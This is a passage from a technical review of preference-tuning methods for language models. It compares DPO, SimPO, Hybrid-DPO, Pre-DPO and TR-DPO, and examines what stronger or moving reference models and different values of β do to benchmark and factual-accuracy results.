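SimPO's early results were strong. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) reports length-controlled scores of 32.1 for SimPO and 26.8 for DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct, and 44.5 and 40.3 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. But those scores come from checkpoints released by SimPO's authors, so they don't show that another team would get the same gap by training its own models. Yuan and colleagues report that SimPO leads by 3.3 to 6.4 points across four starting models. In their own reproductions, they tried only 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO's β. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried lower values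 and found that DPO's best β on UltraFeedback was 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01 for three models, so some of SimPO's lead may come from a poorly tuned DPO.

### When every loss gets its own tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses, trying at least six values of β and usually several learning rates for each. Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Of these, DPO and IPO, a variant with a squared loss, use a reference, while SimPO and ORPO don't. The other four are pointwise, meaning they push the better answer's score up and the worse one's down separately.

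Whether a loss was pairwise mattered more than how it scored an answer. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, a benchmark of harder prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, the pairwise–pointwise split gave the largest difference on every metric. Among the pairwise losses, neither those with a reference nor those without one won consistently. ORPO was best overall on Llama 3.1 8B, while on Mistral, IPO led the length-controlled scores and SimPO led ArenaHard. On a simpler summarisation task with a 3B model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons, SimPO 91.6% and ORPO 90.2%. On maths problems, which need no judge model, there was also no consistent advantage for either way of scoring an answer.

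This is the best evidence that a well-tuned loss can work without a reference. The tuning was uneven on Llama 3.1 8B, though. Only one learning rate was tried for SimPO, because an earlier study had used the same data and model scale, while three were tried for DPO. If that biased the result, it was probably against SimPO.

However, training with all eight losses started from an SFT model, and small learning rates keep a policy fairly close to its starting point even when the loss contains no reference. To see how much this starting point mattered, Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the SFT stage with as little as 1% of its data, about 2,000 conversations. With 1–5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. By about 10%, every method had reached at least 95% of its full-data performance, and the advantage of having a reference had disappeared.

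A reference may therefore help when the starting model is poor, which is surprising because the reference is then equally poor. Perhaps subtracting the reference's margin removes biases, such as one towards short answers, that a longer SFT stage would have reduced. Tuning could also explain the result, because Gorbatovski and colleagues chose each loss's settings with a fully trained SFT model and reused them here, and those settings may suit SimPO and ORPO less well when the starting model is weak.

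### A test on factual questions

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 measure what a judge prefers, so they could miss a loss of factual reliability. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SimPO and DPO on 22,267 factual questions. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct for one pass over 3,000 preference pairs and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95.

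| | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 |
| DPO | 47.1% | 1,641 | 0.378 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the reference has a stabilising role. The 1.7-point gap in accuracy supports their conclusion, since it is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The difference in confident errors, 46 out of more than 22,000 questions, could be due to chance.

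They also describe SimPO as degrading most on every metric, but in their own results the logit gap between the model's top two candidates for the first token grew more with DPO (from 3.61 to 3.92) than with SimPO (to 3.80). They ran each method only once, for a short time, and give no sign of having tuned SimPO's target margin, so their results are a reason to check factual accuracy after training with SimPO rather than a case for keeping the reference.

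### Keeping the reference on some pairs

A loss can also use the reference selectively. In Hybrid-DPO, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the reference margin counts only when the reference ranks the pair correctly. The method replaces Δ_θ − Δ_ref with

Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref).

If the reference gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one, the DPO loss doesn't change. If it gives the worse answer a higher probability, its margin is set to zero, so the pair gets the loss without a reference.

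Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but DPO's weight has dropped to 0.119, whereas Hybrid-DPO's would be 0.731. A β of 1 exaggerates the effect, because at β = 0.01 both weights would be about 0.50. At realistic settings, Hybrid-DPO makes a difference only when the margins are large. With Δ_ref = −100, Δ_θ = −50 and β = 0.01, it raises the weight from 0.38 to 0.62.

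In a matched run on Llama 3 8B, the policy itself ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly when trained with Hybrid-DPO, compared with 55.9% when trained with DPO. The judge also preferred Hybrid-DPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time.

The method's headline scores are higher, but those runs use a better reference (a model already trained with SimPO) and require the policy to gain an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. The table shows length-controlled scores for the two Llama 3 8B models, one that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned from the base model and one that was already instruction-tuned.

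| Method | From base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| SimPO | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| Hybrid-DPO, ordinary reference, extra margin | 29.3 | 45.3 |
| Hybrid-DPO, better reference, extra margin | 34.7 | 49.5 |

The full method beats DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over raw and length-controlled scores on both models. Without either addition, it still leads by 4.7 points, so the change to the reference margin accounts for about half of the gain. But with an ordinary reference, Hybrid-DPO scores slightly below SimPO on both models, by margins that could be noise. Keeping the reference on the pairs it ranks correctly therefore does not clearly improve on dropping it and correcting for length, as SimPO does.

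Hybrid-DPO may also bring back some of the length problem, because in many of the pairs where it ignores the reference, the better answer is longer. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the full method beats DPO by 16.5 points in raw win rate but by only 3.8 after length control, which suggests that its answers are much longer. The other three models show no such discrepancy.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels pose a further risk. When the reference disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, and Hybrid-DPO then trains harder on the mistake than DPO would. The near-ties in UltraFeedback probably include many such pairs.

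## Whether a stronger reference model helps

DPO's loss works with any reference model that can assign a probability to both answers, so a developer can also train the policy against a different, stronger model. Liu and colleagues' third question was whether this improves the result.

### What a different reference changes

When the reference is a copy of the policy, every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5. With a different reference, the weights vary between pairs from the first step. For example, suppose β = 1 and the policy margin Δ_θ on a pair is −5. If the reference margin Δ_ref is +10, the weight is almost exactly 1, and it stays high until the policy margin gets close to +10. If Δ_ref is −10, the weight is 0.007, so the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient. At β = 0.01, the two weights would be 0.54 and 0.49, so the choice of reference would hardly matter at the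 start.

As β grows, the ideal policy approaches the reference. If the reference is the SFT model, a large β therefore holds the policy near its starting point, but if the reference is a better model, it pulls the policy towards that model. With one fixed label per pair, training on a pair never pushes that pair's margin down, so the policy only partly imitates the reference. A large β raises the policy's margins to roughly the reference's level where the reference's margins are higher, and leaves the other pairs nearly unchanged.

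### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used two stronger references. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 ("Mistral v0.2" below) scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, about ten times the size of the policies, scores 34.40. The table gives length-controlled scores for each policy with each reference, and the last column repeats each policy's best score with the SFT model as reference.

| Policy and reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 | Best with SFT model |
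|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, with Mistral v0.2 | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 | 16.25 |
| Mistral, with Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 | 16.25 |
| Tulu, with Mistral v0.2 | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate | 10.46 |
| Tulu, with Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 | 10.46 |

Mistral gained 4.0 points with Mistral v0.2 as the reference model, and the gain doesn't depend on a single run. At the three values of β shared with the earlier sweep, Mistral v0.2 beat the SFT reference by 5.6, 0.9 and 3.0 points.

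The same reference made Tulu worse. Three of the five runs broke down, and the other two scored below the 8.50 that Tulu had before DPO. One of the breakdowns was at β = 0.1, even though Tulu trained without trouble at that β against its own SFT model.

The Llama 3 results are less clear. Tulu's best score rose by only 0.7 points, which could be noise, although Llama 3 also beat the SFT reference at β = 0.1 and 0.01, by 0.9 and 1.3 points. Mistral's scores with Llama 3 rise from 9.59 to 15.37 and then drop to 11.70 as β falls, which suggests that repeat runs would differ a lot. The best of these scores is only 0.9 points below Mistral's best with the SFT model. The evidence that Llama 3 is a bad reference for Mistral comes from the runs at β = 0.1 and 1, where the reference has more influence.

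In the two pairings that improved on the SFT reference, the best β was 1.0, 50 to 100 times the best value with the SFT model. This optimum is approximate, since Mistral's scores for β between 0.1 and 10 are all within 1.5 points of each other. The 3.1-point drop between β = 1.0 and β = 0.01 is clearer.

Liu and colleagues also took their best DPO-trained Mistral, which scored 16.24 in this comparison, and used it as the reference for a new run starting from the SFT model. The new model scored 16.75 at β = 1. At the other four values of β it scored between 14.80 and 15.20, below its reference. They take the 16.75 as further evidence that stronger references help, but a gain of 0.5 in the best of five runs is weak evidence.

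Even Mistral's 4-point gain is less useful than it looks, because the trained model scored 20.25, slightly below its reference's 20.55. Both models have seven billion parameters, so a developer could deploy the reference instead or train it further. Yuan and colleagues report a score of 35.1 for ordinary DPO applied to that reference, Mistral v0.2. Borrowing a reference makes more sense when it is too large to deploy, as Llama 3 70B might be, but the measured gain there was only 0.7 points.

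### Does the reference have to resemble the policy?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the policy, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data. They point out that Mistral did better with a reference built on the same base model, and that Tulu, which is based on Llama 2, did better with a Llama 3 reference.

Four pairings are weak evidence for this conclusion. Each policy had two references, one from its own family, so if family made no difference, both policies would still do better with the same-family reference a quarter of the time. Family is also a loose measure of similarity. Llama 3 70B differs from Tulu in size, generation and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), while Mistral v0.2 is the same size as Tulu.

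The study never measured similarity. Liu and colleagues mention KL divergence as a possible measure but warn that estimates of it would be too noisy because the space of possible answers is so large. DPO training already computes the policy's and the reference's margins for every pair, so they could instead have tested whether references whose margins correlate with the policy's work better.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, come closest to a wider test. They trained one small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, against seven references from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Yi and Phi families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Their main subject was mixtures of references, but they found that six of the seven references, each used alone, beat nearly every mixture. They conclude that the choice of reference matters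 little, and that the reference keeps the text coherent while the policy learns from the preference pairs.

The reference's accuracy hardly predicted the policy's. The correlation was 0.25 on a safety dataset and 0.06 (standard error 0.31) on UltraFeedback. The one bad reference was Phi-3 Medium, which often gave the worse answer a much higher probability. That fits the DPO gradient, in which a large negative Δ_ref brings a pair's weight close to zero. It suggests that the reference's margins on the training pairs matter more than its model family.

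However, these results only weaken the similarity hypothesis and don't refute it. The runs lasted just 100 to 200 steps, and β was not fully tuned. Wu and Echarghaoui also measured ranking accuracy, not the quality of generated answers, and a model can rank well but write nothing usable, as Tulu's breakdown at β = 0.005 showed.

### What the tokenizer result means

The Tulu and Llama 3 pairing bears on a theoretical reading of DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing an answer as a series of decisions, one per token. They show that DPO can then represent any reward on individual tokens that is consistent with the preferences, in the form

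r(s, a) = β · log π(a|s) − β · log π_ref(a|s),

where a is the next token and s is the prompt plus everything written so far. Summed over an answer, these rewards give DPO's usual implicit reward. In one example, they altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer so that the salary became 250k and the job a management position. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model picked out both errors, even though training had used only whole-answer preferences.

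The formula needs both models to give a probability to the same token after the same text. If one tokenizer splits a word in two and the other doesn't, the models have no matching token to compare there. The DPO loss needs only each model's total log-probability for the whole answer, so training is still possible.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy and the reference don't always need to use the same tokens. Their run supports this in that Tulu trained normally and scored above its starting point. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a shared vocabulary. When the tokenizers differ, a developer can still compare the models over whole words or sentences where both tokenizers break at the same places, but can't compare them token by token.

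### A reference that has already seen the data

Pre-DPO, the method of Pan and colleagues, gets its better reference from the policy's own training. The developer first trains the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO and freezes the result as a "guiding" reference. Then the developer trains the original SFT model with DPO on the same pairs, using the guiding reference. The reuse run on Mistral followed the same procedure.

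Pan and colleagues explain the benefit as a reweighting of the data. Suppose the SFT model has a margin of −20 on each of three pairs, and the first round changed these margins to +30, −20 and −40. At β = 0.1, the second round starts with weights of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.12. Training therefore focuses on the pairs that the model was able to learn in the first round and gives less weight to those that conflicted with the rest.

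The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for each first-round method and for Pre-DPO with that model as its reference.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, from base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

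The average gain is 2.5 points. Several of the gains would be unconvincing alone, but all eight scores improved, as did seven of eight on ArenaHard. Every model also beat its reference, which Mistral failed to do when Mistral v0.2 was the reference. This is much better evidence that a stronger reference helps than the original study provides.

Pre-DPO takes two training runs, so Pan and colleagues compared it with two passes of ordinary DPO. On the 3B Instruct model, the second pass lowered the score from 36.3 to 35.2, while Pre-DPO scored 39.3. On the 3B model trained from base, two passes scored 11.0 and Pre-DPO scored 12.5. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, at least on the Instruct model.

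The evidence for the reweighting explanation is weaker. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves, A and B, and trained a guiding reference on each. A 3B Qwen model trained on A scored 13.9 with the reference trained on A and 12.9 with the one trained on B. When the model was trained on B, it scored 14.1 with the B reference and 13.8 with the A reference. Both differences favour the reference trained on the same pairs as the model, but both are small enough to be noise.

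They also found higher average weights at the end of training than with ordinary DPO. Any reference with larger margins would have this effect, because the policy then needs a larger margin of its own before the gradient fades. Adding a constant margin to every pair would also raise the weights, without singling out any pairs as easier to learn. A comparison with such a constant would show whether singling out pairs matters.

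Pan and colleagues' tuning does support the study's finding about β. The best value was higher with a guiding reference in seven of eight cases and unchanged in the other. For the 7B Qwen model trained from base, it rose from 0.005 to 0.2. None of the eight reached 1.0, the best value Liu and colleagues found, although the search for DPO's β extended that far. With the SFT model as reference, β has to be small so that the policy can move away from it. A guiding reference removes much of that need, and a larger β lets the reference's margins affect the weights more.

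### Moving the reference during training

A developer can also update the reference during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the problem this addresses as a stale reference, where the KL penalty grows as the policy improves until it blocks further progress. Strictly speaking, DPO's loss has no KL term, and the gradient weight fades instead.

The best-known remedy is TR-DPO (for "trust region"), from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. It has two versions. The soft update mixes the parameters of the two models after every step,

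π_ref ← α · π_θ + (1 − α) · π_ref,

and the hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A hard update returns every pair's weight to 0.5. The soft update keeps the weights near 0.5 throughout if α is large. At α = 0.6, the reference trails the policy by an average of two thirds of a step, so it exerts almost no pull. Pan and colleagues make a similar criticism, that frequent updates weaken the constraint and even out the weights.

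In theory, updating the reference between stages amounts to lowering β. If each of k stages used the previous stage's policy as its reference and reached its optimum for the same reward, the final policy would be proportional to π_ref · exp(k · r/β), where π_ref is the original reference. A single run from π_ref at β/k has the same optimum.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving the reference does more than that in practice. The loss flattens as the gradient weights approach zero, and they suspect that a policy that has begun to make both answers less likely then has trouble recovering, with probability shifting to answers outside the data. They expect that resetting the reference would restore the gradient in time. This worked as predicted in a toy problem, though a restored gradient still acts only on the difference between the two answers.

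"Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment" also compares DPO with TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, at several values of β on a 2.8B Pythia model. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, GPT-4 rated the quality of TR-DPO's answers higher than that of DPO's, and TR-DPO's answers kept their quality at divergences where DPO's had started to deteriorate. This is the most direct evidence that a small β can't fully replace updating the reference model, but it comes from 150 deliberately provocative prompts.

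On Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled gains were large for the model trained from base and smaller for the Instruct model.

| Method | From base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 8.5 | 24.9 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| TR-DPO, soft (α = 0.8) | 27.3 | 43.5 |
| TR-DPO, hard (τ = 32) | 27.7 | 42.8 |

The DPO scores come from the SimPO paper, so the comparison mixes two teams' training runs. As a check, Yuan and colleagues' tests also found that TR-DPO beat DPO on all four starting models, by 7.5 and 5.8 points on the two Llama models and by 2.3 and 1.4 on the two Mistral models. The advantage seems real but depends heavily on the model. In the earlier Pythia experiments, which covered three model sizes and two tasks, TR-DPO won more comparisons than it lost in eight of twelve settings.

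A moving reference can also carry mistakes forward. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3B Llama model, generating new pairs each round and using the last round's policy as the next reference. With 10% of the labels deliberately flipped, performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. To counter this, they build each reference by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with learned weights. The final model's answers beat the SFT model's 68.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when the weights could collapse onto a single past policy. This is some evidence for using a reference that lags well behind the policy.

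### Pairs that a better reference still gets wrong

Stronger reference models still misrank many pairs. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B, and even the one already trained with SimPO assigned the worse answer a higher total probability on about 45% of pairs. That model was still a better reference for Hybrid-DPO than the SFT model, which lowered scores by 4.1 points on average when used in its place. But under ordinary DPO, the gradient on these misranked pairs can fade too early, and the larger β that suits a strong reference makes it fade sooner.

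Some of the 45% are probably mislabelled pairs or near-ties, where a weak gradient helps. In many others, the better answer may simply be longer, and a stronger reference won't fix that as long as the loss sums log-probabilities over whole answers.
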